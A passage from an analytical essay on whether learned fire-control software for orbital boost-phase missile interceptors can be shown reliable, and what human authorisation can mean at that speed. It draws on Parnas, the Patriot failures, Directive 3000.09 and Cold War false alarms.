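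The most detailed recent test of learning in this kind of task simulated a different weapon, an interceptor inside the upper atmosphere. In *Reinforcement Learning for Target Jerk Estimation in Interceptor Homing Phase*, Gaudet, Durant and Furfaro (2026) had the interceptor close on a hypersonic target that weaved or turned suddenly. They kept a standard tracking filter, which should make the software easier to certify for flight. They added a network that learned, through trial and error in many simulated engagements, to estimate how quickly the target's acceleration was changing.

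They ran 5,000 simulations for each case and counted a pass within 25 cm as a hit. Against a mixture of weaves and turns, the learned version hit 62% of the time, compared with 40% for the standard filter and 47% for a more advanced filter that switches between several models of the target's motion. Sensor noise and the target's evasion account for most of the remaining misses. When the interceptor had noisy position measurements but knew the target's exact velocity, it hit 91% of the time. They calculated that a defender would need 1.9 interceptors with the standard filter to match one with the learned version.

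Gaudet and colleagues also tested manoeuvres that were not included in the network's training. Against a weave whose rhythm kept changing, the learned version hit 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the standard filter. But against a simple step, in which the target suddenly begins to accelerate in one direction, the standard filter hit 83% of the time and the learned version only 72%. They conclude that their method generalises well, which is fair for most of the cases they tried. The exception matters for boost-phase interception because a missile's acceleration changes abruptly every time a stage burns out. Engineers would have to include those changes in training, and they could not be sure that they had thought of every other manoeuvre.

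## Whether reliability can be shown before the system is used

A commander asked to let fire-control software shoot by itself would want to know how often it fails. Engineers can count failures in simulation, as Gaudet and colleagues did, but nobody can stage a real nuclear attack as a test. In 1985, American computer scientists argued over whether such software could ever be trusted enough for Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

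### Parnas and the Eastport group

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a set of essays, David Parnas argued that a strategic defence system could not be shown to be reliable before it was used. Parnas, a computer scientist, had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. He wrote the essays to explain why he was resigning from a panel that advised the SDI office on computing.

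Parnas wrote that large programs become reliable through use. Nobody expects them to work the first time, and managers release them once new errors turn up slowly enough, without knowing that the programs are correct. Programmers then keep correcting them in the field. He recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile shield could not be corrected this way, because its first realistic test would be the war itself, which would end before anyone could find and fix a fault.

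He also objected that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Software can keep working when parts of a system break, he argued, but only if breakdowns are rare and independent, and an attacker would try to break many parts at once.

The SDI office conceded part of this. One of its officials, Commander James Offutt, told The New York Times (1985) it was "probably true" that existing programming techniques would not be reliable enough, and said the research was meant to find better ones. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas's answer was that the programs he had seen proved correct were under 500 lines long, that a proof shows only that a program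 meets its specification, and that nobody could write a trustworthy specification for an attack that had never happened.

The panel continued without him. Its report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), agreed with him that the software would contain errors and that a full-scale test was impossible short of a war. But the panel thought that adequate software could be built if engineers designed the shield around it. The contractors who briefed the panel had instead chosen sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later.

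The panel wanted to divide the shield into small groups of satellites, each able to fight by itself. It compared this design to nuclear missiles, which the United States trusts without ever having fired them in a mass attack. One missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's, so if a type hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about four in five to work in a war. If the groups of satellites were independent, planners could likewise use small tests to estimate the reliability of the whole shield. Without close coordination, two satellites would sometimes fire at the same missile, and the panel estimated that this would require about 20% more shots. It considered the extra hardware worthwhile because the software could be tested in pieces.

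The comparison is weaker than it looks. A nuclear missile does not have to work out whether an attack is under way, so its tests need only show that it flies and hits its target. Satellites that act separately can also fail together. If one computer breaks down, the others carry on, but an error in a program they all run could make them all misread the same rocket in the same way. The Eastport Study Group hoped to avoid this by having different companies build different parts, because it thought errors in one company's software were unlikely to recur in another's.

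In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a simplified program to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on more than a thousand inputs, far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones.

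In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, took a view closer to Parnas's. It judged that the shield had a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", meaning a loss of at least 90% of performance, the first time it was used in a real war. It noted that the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use and modification. SDI officials replied that Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Aegis ship defences had also entered service without complete system tests. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the office's claims about software. But *Strategic Defense Initiative Organization software testing initiative*, a study for the SDI programme itself, also found a gap between the testing the shield would need and the technology likely to be available.

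### How Brilliant Pebbles ended

Brilliant Pebbles, which physicists at Lawrence Livermore proposed in 1987, was about as decentralised as a missile defence system could be. Each interceptor would carry its own sensors and a computer powerful enough to find and pursue a missile without a central battle station. After the Cold War, President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defence against limited attacks, and the planned number of interceptors fell from several thousand to between 750 and 1,000.

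The design could have tested the Eastport argument, but work ended before it did. Livermore attempted three flights. In August 1990 an explosive bolt fired too early and wrecked the experiment. In April 1991 the interceptor failed to pick up its target and steered badly, largely because of faulty gyroscopes. In October 1992 the booster began to break up after 17 seconds, and the safety officer destroyed it. Congress had already turned against early deployment, and the Pentagon stopped work in December 1993. The failures are good evidence of how hard the hardware was to build. It remains unknown whether thousands of separate computers would have made sound decisions in a war, because no prototype reached the point of making one.

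Golden Dome is probably less decentralised than Brilliant Pebbles. Its interceptors are to rely on other satellites for most of their tracking, and the programme strongly emphasises combining data from many sensors. This should improve each track, but it makes the interceptors less independent of one another, and the Eastport panel's reasoning depended on that independence. One fault in the shared tracking software could misdirect every interceptor in range.

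### What learned software changes

Some of Parnas's premises are out of date. Programs far larger than any he knew now run reliably every day, and SpaceX controls thousands of satellites, though without an enemy trying to confuse the system. Researchers have proved the correctness of much longer programs than they could when he wrote, including seL4, the core of an operating system, which has nearly 9,000 lines. Parnas also worried that nobody could predict how long the software would take to compute an answer in battle. A typical neural network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so its computing time is easier to guarantee for one target, though not for an unknown number of targets.

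His remarks on artificial intelligence were about a different technology, in which programmers copied rules of thumb from human experts and added another whenever the old ones failed. He complained that the resulting programs were "poorly understood and hard to predict". Neural networks learn from examples instead of experts' rules, but the same complaint can be made about them.

An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and trust it at the loads in between, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. Ordinary software can't be trusted this way, because changing one digit of the input can make it follow a different branch of the code. A neural network is usually a continuous function, but its output can change so steeply that a tiny difference in the input reverses the answer. An engineer who has tested two similar launches therefore still cannot be sure about one that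 falls between them. Formal proof does not help much. Engineers might prove that the network's answer never changes when the brightness varies by 1%, but they cannot prove that the answer is right, because they have no formal definition of an attack.

Parnas's argument about the enemy still holds. Missiles, decoys and tactics can change on the day of an attack, and no amount of computing power would let a programmer predict them.

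The premise that the software cannot be tested realistically has changed most, because it now holds only for the software's response to a real attack. Warning satellites already detect thousands of harmless launches a year, and each is a realistic test of whether the software would have fired by mistake.

The purpose of missile defence has also become more modest. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), Parnas argued that the United States could not abandon nuclear deterrence, as Reagan hoped to do, if it could not trust the shield. Peters and other supporters of Golden Dome want to strengthen deterrence, and a shield that might fail can still help with that. But this lower standard applies only to missiles that get through. Shooting down a satellite launcher is no more acceptable when the defence is meant only to add to an attacker's doubts.

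### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose the software has seen n harmless launches and has not wanted to fire at any of them. If its true rate of wrongful engagement is p, and the launches are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which values of p would make the record surprising, in the sense of having less than a 5% chance. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

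gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a clean record over n trials shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

At ten thousand launches a year, a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean one wrongful engagement a decade, which many people would think too many. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than this takes about 300,000 trials without an error, or about 474,000 if one error occurs.

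| Evidence | Clean trials | Highest failure rate it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty intercept tests, all successful | 20 | 14% |
| A year of the world's launches to orbit (roughly) | 300 | 1% |
| A year of missile launches seen by warning satellites, low estimate | 4,000 | 0.075% |
| The same, high estimate | 15,000 | 0.02% |
| Needed to show one in 100,000 | 300,000 | 0.001% |

The two estimates of annual missile launches come from the shift figures Hayes cites for Buckley Space Force Base. At those rates, collecting 300,000 trials would take 20 to 75 years.

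Most of those launches would also be easy cases, such as short-range rockets that could not reach the United States. Space launches are harder to judge, and there are only about 300 a year. About half use the same rocket, SpaceX's Falcon 9, so they are far from independent. If the software judges every rocket of a given type the same way, 300 launches by 30 types of rocket amount to only 30 trials. Even if the software made no errors in those 30 trials, its failure rate on a new type of rocket could still be nearly 10%.

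Under this rule, a trial period without errors, however long, is still consistent with up to three errors in the next period of the same length, since 3/n times n is always 3. For example, a year without errors cannot by itself rule out three wrongful engagements in the following year.

### Flight tests and the missing simulation

Flight tests instead measure whether the interceptor hits its target. The ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California have had about twenty intercept tests since 1999, and a little over half have succeeded. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the latest annual assessment from the Pentagon's operational test office, reports that the system has demonstrated it can stop "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures. It lists no live shot by these interceptors among the tests for fiscal 2025. The closest test was in June 2025, when a new radar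 tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile and the system simulated the interception.

That is a thin record for weapons in service for two decades, and boost-phase interceptors would start with none. The tests are also limited in realism, as DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency often designs them to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to reproduce combat. In December 2024 the office rejected the agency's test plan for lack of flight-test resources. Two replacement ships the agency needs to collect data are now fully or partly funded, but it does not expect them to be fully operational until fiscal 2030 and 2031, after the planned demonstration of orbital interceptors.

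Simulation is the obvious alternative to traditional testing, and a computer could simulate 300,000 launches in a short time. The Eastport Study Group thought that simulation of "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse" could largely, though not completely, replace such testing. It wanted different teams to build several simulators and outsiders to check them, so that each simulator would expose mistakes in the others.

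The existing programme falls well short of that. According to DOT&E, the Missile Defense Agency was developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile-defence system but cut the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the next year. The office says that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a simulation. Independent reviewers have accredited more of the agency's models than before, but the agency still lacks validated models of the debris left after an interception. Enemy missiles have also been developing faster than the agency's targets and threat models, as the office has complained since fiscal 2021.

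Money could repair much of this. It would not remove distribution shift, whose effect on a proof is easy to state:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + d

Here d measures how far the mix of real launches differs from the simulated mix, from 0 if the two are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. Ten million clean simulated launches would bring the first term down to about 0.00003%, but if d is 1%, the guarantee is no better than 1% however many launches are simulated. The only way to learn the size of d is to compare the simulator with real launches, and simulation was meant to make up for the shortage of those.

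An opponent can make d larger on purpose, because a foreign missile designer would study the software for weak points. The test office wants the agency to use more "parametric" targets, which are simulated missiles whose features testers can vary methodically. These would catch some surprises, but they cover only the features that somebody thought to vary.

Adding satellites does not add evidence either, because five satellites that watch the same launch with the same software supply only one trial. Shared errors also make voting less effective. Suppose three classifiers each mistake one harmless launch in 1,000 for an attack, and the system fires only if at least two of them call the launch an attack. If their mistakes are independent, the system fires on about three harmless launches in a million. If a tenth of each classifier's mistakes come from a cause that affects all three, the figure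 rises to about 100 in a million. Such causes would include training the classifiers on the same recordings, or a cyberattack. DOT&E says nobody has rigorously tested the whole missile-defence system against a cyberattack in realistic conditions.

Updates also make reliability harder to show, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. Retraining a network to correct one mistake can change its answers elsewhere. If engineers issue a new version every three months, each version will encounter at most about 4,000 real launches before it is replaced. Engineers should replay old recordings through the new version, but a recording they have used to find and correct a fault no longer counts as an independent trial, because the system has been adjusted to handle it.

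### Recognising an unfamiliar launch

It would help if the software could detect launches unlike anything in its training data. Some detectors treat low confidence as a warning, but this works poorly for very unfamiliar inputs. A classifier's confidence usually reflects how well a launch fits one known type compared with the others, and a new rocket may fit one much better than the rest. Other detectors measure how far a launch lies from the training examples, but somebody has to choose how to define that distance. A new missile might match old satellite launchers in brightness and speed and differ only in a feature the measure ignores.

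Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar launches would not settle how the system should respond to them. The first real attack would be unfamiliar, because nobody has recordings of one. A system that holds fire on anything unfamiliar may therefore fail to stop the attack it was built for, but if it operates as normal regardless, the detector serves no purpose. Holding fire is clearly better in peacetime, when an unfamiliar rocket is far more likely to be new than hostile, but in a war the odds may be reversed.

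Some methods offer a formal guarantee in place of a warning. Conformal prediction, the best known, uses past cases with known answers to decide how cautious the software must be. The software may then name more than one type, reporting for example that a launch could be either a missile or a satellite launcher. The method guarantees that the types named include the true one in, say, 99% of cases, however bad the underlying network is.

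The guarantee assumes that new launches are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that if all of them were shuffled together, no one could tell which came later. Peacetime launches fit this assumption closely enough for the method to be useful, though the fit gradually worsens as new rockets are introduced. An attack designed to deceive the software violates the assumption completely.

The guarantee has two other limits. The 99% is an average over all launches, so if satellite launchers make up 1% of them, the software could misjudge every one and still meet the guarantee. Engineers can calculate a separate guarantee for each type of rocket, but each type then needs its own set of past cases. The number of past cases also limits how strong the guarantee can be. To guarantee an error rate of one in 100,000 and still give a useful answer, the method needs at least 99,999 past cases. That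 is fewer than 300,000, but it would still take many years of launches to collect them.

### What Patriot did in 1991 and 2003

Patriot, an American ground-based air and missile defence system that can fire automatically, showed faults in two wars that testing had missed or that nobody had acted on.

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery defending the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office, which audits programmes for Congress, traced the failure to a timekeeping error in the software. The system's clock counted tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, so the computer cut the number short, which introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, and the error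 had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud moves so fast that this error made the radar look for it nearly 700 metres from the right place.

The Army had expected crews to run Patriots for only a few hours at a time, so the battery failed in conditions its designers had not planned for. This was distribution shift in software that used no machine learning. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli crews had reported that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of running. The Army wrote a correction within days and warned its crews against "very long" running times, but did not say how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

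The episode supports Parnas on two points. Field use exposed a fault that earlier testing had missed, and debugging in wartime nearly worked. An orbital interceptor might have to face a large attack without weeks of smaller ones beforehand to reveal such a fault.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed badly, that Patriot operated largely automatically, and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Relying on automation might have suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, probably hitting all of them, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. The board noted that this created millions of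 chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could be expected.

The British inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing on the battery's radar. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, instead of the few that Iraq might have had. The battery was also working without its full communications equipment, so it lacked a wider picture of air traffic. A flight test with one incoming missile would probably not have revealed any of this.

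More testing would not necessarily have saved the aircraft, because evidence of a fault helps only if someone has the duty and the money to act on it. Earlier exercises had already revealed the poor identification of friendly aircraft, and the board said it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a fix.

### The case for building up trust in stages

Defenders of automation can point to a much better recent record. DOT&E reports that Aegis destroyers engaged Iranian missiles aimed at Israel in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and that the ground-based THAAD system demonstrated its capability against Iranian and Houthi missiles. Patriot "showed some capability" when Iran fired a salvo at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in 2025. The Missile Defense Agency has used these battles to improve its software and decide what to test next.

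This is good evidence that automated tracking and guidance can work in a war. It is weaker evidence about wrongful engagement from orbit, because these defences had radar, more time and an enemy known to be firing. The public record is also incomplete. The test office has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine, and says recent THAAD software updates still need proper operational testing.

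The SDI officials' reply about Minuteman is also partly persuasive. Nobody has shown that a human crew would misjudge fewer than one launch in 100,000, so it would be odd to refuse software for lacking a proof that human crews lack too. But a fair comparison would need to test a crew and a network on the same recorded launches with the same time limit. Crews also differ from one another, so one crew's mistake is less likely to recur at every station than a fault in shared software, which would be present everywhere.

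Designers can also reduce how much they need to prove. The Eastport Study Group advised them to separate critical errors from those the system could tolerate. In fire control, they might put a short fixed rule between the learned classifier and the weapon. Suppose the rule permitted automatic fire only at rockets rising from known silo fields, and that fewer than one harmless launch in 100,000 came from those fields without notice. The system would then meet the target whatever the classifier did. Anyone could inspect the rule, and decades of launch records could support the figure. However, the rule would also prevent automatic fire at mobile missiles, and an attacker would soon work that out. A fallback that handed such cases to a person or to the ground-based interceptors would need its own testing.

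The most useful step would be to connect the software to the warning satellites with no weapon attached, let it judge every real launch, and record when it would have fired. Engineers could then check its decisions against what each rocket turned out to be. The Eastport panel proposed a similar test for satellites already in orbit, but with simulated data. The Missile Defense Agency already does part of this with friendly launches. It collected data and exercised its communication links during two Air Force missile tests in February and May 2025.

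Silent running could start well before any interceptor exists. Two years of it would give 8,000 to 30,000 trials. With no failures, 8,000 trials would rule out a failure rate above about 0.04%, and 30,000 would rule out one above 0.01%. If the software tried to fire at a rocket carrying a weather satellite, nobody would be hurt and engineers would have found the fault. The results would also be more informative than the praise for Golden Dome's first software tests, provided the Pentagon published the number of launches and errors. They would not show how many real attacks the software would miss.

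That evidence could support a staged release, in which the Pentagon first allowed automatic fire only for short periods and in the cases with the best record. Shorter periods greatly reduce the expected number of wrongful engagements. Suppose the software had a clean silent record over 15,000 launches, which leaves open a failure rate of up to 0.02%. If automatic fire were on all year, the expected number could be as high as three. If it were on for one week, with about 290 launches, the expected number would be at most 0.06, or about one chance in 17 of a wrongful engagement.

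Some governments might accept one chance in 17 when a nuclear attack seemed likely, though few would at any other time. But the estimate assumes that launches in that week would resemble those in the software's track record. In a crisis, other countries might test missiles without notice, replace lost satellites in a hurry or launch decoys to see how the Americans responded.

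## What human authorisation can mean at this speed

People could authorise a shot seconds before it happens, at the start of a crisis, or years in advance through a written rule. Deciding later lets them know more about the particular rocket but leaves them less time to think.

### The same launch under four arrangements

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a solid-fuel rocket lifts off without advance notice from a truck in northern China. It could be a missile, but a Chinese company also launches small satellites from trucks on the solid-fuel Kuaizhou-1A rocket. On Wright's timeline, the defence has its first firing solution 45 seconds after launch. An officer's options then depend on which of four arrangements is in force.

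| Arrangement | What the person knows when deciding | What she can still change | Who answers for a mistaken shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | The launch site, 45 to 75 seconds of track and the software's rating | Whether this interceptor leaves | The officer who approved it, and the commander whose rules she followed |
| Veto during a countdown | The same, or less if the countdown is short | The same, if she acts in time | The officer who let it run, and the commander who made firing the default |
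| Switching the system on in a crisis | The political situation and recent intelligence, but nothing about this rocket | Where automatic fire applies and for how long | Whoever switched it on |
| Standing rules | Past launches and test results, but neither this crisis nor this rocket | The rule, for later launches | The officials who signed the rule, some of whom may have left |

An officer may see the same information whether she has to approve each shot or can only veto it, but the two arrangements differ in what happens if she does nothing. Suppose she reaches a correct judgement within ten seconds half the time and otherwise does nothing. Requiring her approval would then block half the shots at real missiles, while relying on her veto would let through half the shots the software proposes by mistake.

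Which is worse depends on how many alarms are real. With one attack in 10,000 launches, the hypothetical software described earlier raised about eleven alarms, of which one was real. Requiring approval would prevent all ten wrongful engagements but would carry an even chance of missing the real missile. With a veto, about five of the wrongful engagements would go ahead. When half of all launches were attacks, 999 alarms in 1,000 were real. For every 1,000 alarms, requiring approval would then give up about 500 shots at real missiles to prevent one mistake, so a veto would clearly be better.

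The countdown could also continue after the interceptor launches. If the homing vehicle can receive an order to miss, the officer has most of its 130-second flight to send one, and this extra time doesn't require a heavier satellite. She would see the target rocket drop its first stage, and might see it begin to level off towards orbit. This is the most promising way to give a person more time, though an interceptor ordered to miss can't be used against the next missile.

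Someone who switches the system on in a crisis may know things that satellites cannot observe, such as whether American and Chinese ships are already shooting at each other. She can take hours to decide and consult other people, but her decision covers every rocket that rises until she changes her mind. Under standing rules, software also checks whether the conditions for automatic fire hold, so nobody has to recognise the crisis. Officials could spend months writing such a rule and test it against old launches. But if none of them thought of satellites launched from trucks, nobody would be there to notice the omission when such a launch took place.

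The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little power to prevent it. An officer who approves a shot because a screen shows 97% fits that description well. With standing rules, the risk is instead that no one is held responsible, because the many engineers, lawyers and officials who contribute to them can each blame someone else.

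### Guetlein's adjustable setting

Guetlein proposes to move between these arrangements as circumstances change. Gopalaswamy and Dant report him saying at the Air and Space Forces Association's conference that humans can have full control in peacetime, and that as the threat accelerates "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* dates his appearance at the conference, held in Maryland, to 14 September 2026. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* similarly describes senior military leaders as seeing a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command and control.

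The arithmetic of alarms supports the general idea, since human approval makes sense when nearly all alarms are false and automatic fire makes more sense when nearly all are real. Guetlein is also more cautious than Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon official who thinks physics rules out boost-phase interception from orbit. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports her argument that Golden Dome as a whole needs command and control that makes decisions without human input.

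Pentagon policy on targeting seems to be moving the same way. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement is hard to reconcile with the upper end of Guetlein's range unless turning the system on counts as being in the loop.

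Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated. The likely candidates are the president, the defence secretary and the head of Northern Command, which defends the American homeland. An Air University article describes Northern Command's new Joint Task Force Gold as the operational arm of Golden Dome. Defense Daily reports that the task force has about 100 people in Colorado. Running the system from day to day does not necessarily give the task force authority to make it automatic.

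The choice of who can switch the system to automatic fire matters most for the attack that the first stage of Golden Dome should stop, an attempt to kill the national leadership. Such an attack would probably come as a surprise, so the system would still be in its peacetime setting, with any gaps in coverage caused by waiting for approval. If only the president could change the setting, the first missile might kill the only person able to do it. Allowing a general to change it would solve that problem, but one more person could then start automatic fire by mistake.

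Restoring human approval may be harder than switching to automatic fire. An officer who restores it a day too early might be responsible for the loss of a city, while one who leaves the system automatic for another week would probably suffer no consequences. A time limit would change that incentive. If automatic fire ended after 12 hours unless a named commander renewed it, the commander would have to justify continuing it rather than ending it.

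Even with a time limit, designers must decide what the satellites should do if they lose contact with the ground. If they hold fire, an enemy can disarm them by jamming the link, but if they keep firing, nobody can restore human control until contact returns. Designers could let a satellite keep its last setting for a few minutes and then hold fire. This would limit both dangers without removing either, and an enemy able to jam the link for longer could still disarm the satellite.

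An opponent might also manipulate the level of automation, as Gopalaswamy and Dant fear. If moving mobile launchers out of their garrisons raised that level, China could move them, wait for the system to become automatic, and launch cheap research rockets to use up interceptors. It could also keep its launchers in garrison before a surprise attack so that the American system stayed in its slower setting. Secrecy offers some protection, and Guetlein told the September conference that the programme deliberately discloses little about its architecture. But a country that does not know what triggers automatic fire cannot take care to avoid triggering it.

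A single worldwide setting makes these problems worse. A war with North Korea would not justify firing automatically at rockets rising from French Guiana, where Europe launches its satellites. Separate settings for each region would put fewer harmless launches at risk, and an opponent who triggered automatic fire in one region would gain less.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers their design, testing and use. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) calls it the first major update since the 2012 original, which he helped draft as head of the working group.

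The Pentagon may soon replace its 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 the White House announced a memorandum by President Trump on AI in national security, which ordered an update of departmental policy. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, identifies this as the policy on autonomy in weapons and reports that the Pentagon has 90 days to update it. The deadline would have fallen in early September. No replacement appears to have become public, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued in July for updating the definitions without rewriting them completely.

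The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. It does not require a person to approve each shot, and a commander could exercise judgement by switching a system on. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the phrase over from 2012 without clarifying it, and the Arms Control Association also noted that "appropriate" was still undefined. A flexible standard is defensible for a policy that covers everything from torpedoes to satellites, but it does not settle the dispute over orbital interceptors, because all four arrangements could satisfy it.

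Other parts are more demanding. The Pentagon must test a system realistically enough to be confident that it will work against opponents who adapt. If the weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. An interceptor that could not receive orders after release would have trouble obtaining that input, though it could still comply by stopping itself. The technology must also be open to audit, trained staff must be able to explain it, and operators need clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

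Autonomous weapons need a senior review in addition to the usual procurement checks. The officials responsible for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a system before formal development. The vice chairman and the officials responsible for policy and for procurement must then approve it before the armed forces field it. A substantial change in its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review, so retraining an approved interceptor's software could trigger one. The deputy defence secretary may waive the review for urgent military need.

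Two of the directive's exemptions from this review could matter here. One covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. An interceptor that always needed human approval would probably qualify. But the exemption applies only to systems "without any modes of operation" in which they are meant to work autonomously, and the directive requires senior review for systems with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. Guetlein's adjustable setting would therefore disqualify the interceptor even if operators never set it to work autonomously.

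The other exemption covers operator-supervised systems that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The systems must be protecting either installations with personnel or platforms with people aboard, such as ships. The Navy's close-in guns are the obvious example.

A lawyer for the programme could reasonably argue that orbital interceptors fall under the exemption. A missile is a materiel target because it is equipment with nobody aboard. Three minutes is time-critical, and hundreds of missiles would be a saturation attack. The exemption also allows "networked defense", in which the weapon is away from the installation it protects, and this could describe a satellite on the far side of the world.

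The words "local defense" and "static defense of installations" are much harder to satisfy. A system that defends a continent is not defending an installation, and attacking a missile over its own launch site is not local defence in any ordinary sense. A ship's gun fires at something already approaching the ship, but at 45 seconds the defender cannot know which installation, if any, the missile threatens. The exemption also assumes an "attempted" attack, and during boost the software may still be determining whether there is one.

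The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that lets people intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A system with a ten-second veto might formally meet that definition, but one that fires immediately and cannot call the interceptor back would not.

The policy's wording therefore requires the senior review for a boost-phase interceptor that can fire by itself. The argument for an exemption is stronger for midcourse, when the defence can calculate where the warhead will land and an officer has minutes to intervene, and stronger still for the Patriot batteries that may protect Washington in the first stage. The review requirement does not make automatic boost-phase fire unlawful or contrary to policy, because the same senior officials could approve it. They do not normally publish such reviews, so outsiders cannot tell whether one has begun. The first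 approval must be in place by the start of "formal development", but it is unclear when the Space Force's prize competition reaches that point.

### Three warnings that people disbelieved

Defenders of human control often point to the Cold War, when officers rejected computer warnings of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and dismissed the warning after about six minutes.

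On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers rejected the warning within minutes because the missile count kept changing in ways that made no sense and NORAD's sensors again showed nothing. The same error occurred three days later, and only then did engineers trace it to a faulty 46-cent chip.

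The Soviet case was closer to the problem of orbital interceptors because the sensor was wrong. On 26 September 1983, warning satellites reported one American missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no radar confirmation. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm, though he later said he had been only about half sure. Investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered as missile exhaust.

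In all three cases, people noticed something that the automated warning had missed. But they needed minutes to do so, and the American officers also needed a second set of sensors. Neither is available while a missile is boosting. Petrov took five minutes, which is longer than a solid-fuel missile burns. Allowing even 30 seconds, a tenth of that time, makes Wright's satellites nearly three times as heavy.

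Petrov's reasoning would also be less useful today. He doubted a warning of five missiles because he expected an all-out attack. Peters and other supporters want Golden Dome to defend against limited attacks, in which a real warning might show five missiles. An officer who reasoned as Petrov did would then hold fire against the kind of attack the shield is meant to stop.

The record also contains only false warnings. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that in the 18 months to June 1980, American crews had to assess 147 sensor reports as possible attacks, none of which was real. An officer who disbelieved every warning without looking at the data would have been right each time. The episodes are good evidence that people can resist a false warning when they have time, but they cannot show how often people would recognise a real attack.

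### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake. They were fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both civilian and military traffic. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. It didn't answer their radio warnings, and the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

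The ship's Aegis computer had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the Airbus climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal, yet men in the control room told Rogers it was descending towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the crew were under stress and had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. An officer approving a boost-phase shot would have about 30 seconds.

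An automatic system would not necessarily have spared the airliner. A rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian signal would have spared it. But a rule that allowed firing on any aircraft that came within a set distance and ignored warnings would have led to the same mistake Rogers made, perhaps sooner, since he let the Airbus come closer than he first intended before he fired.

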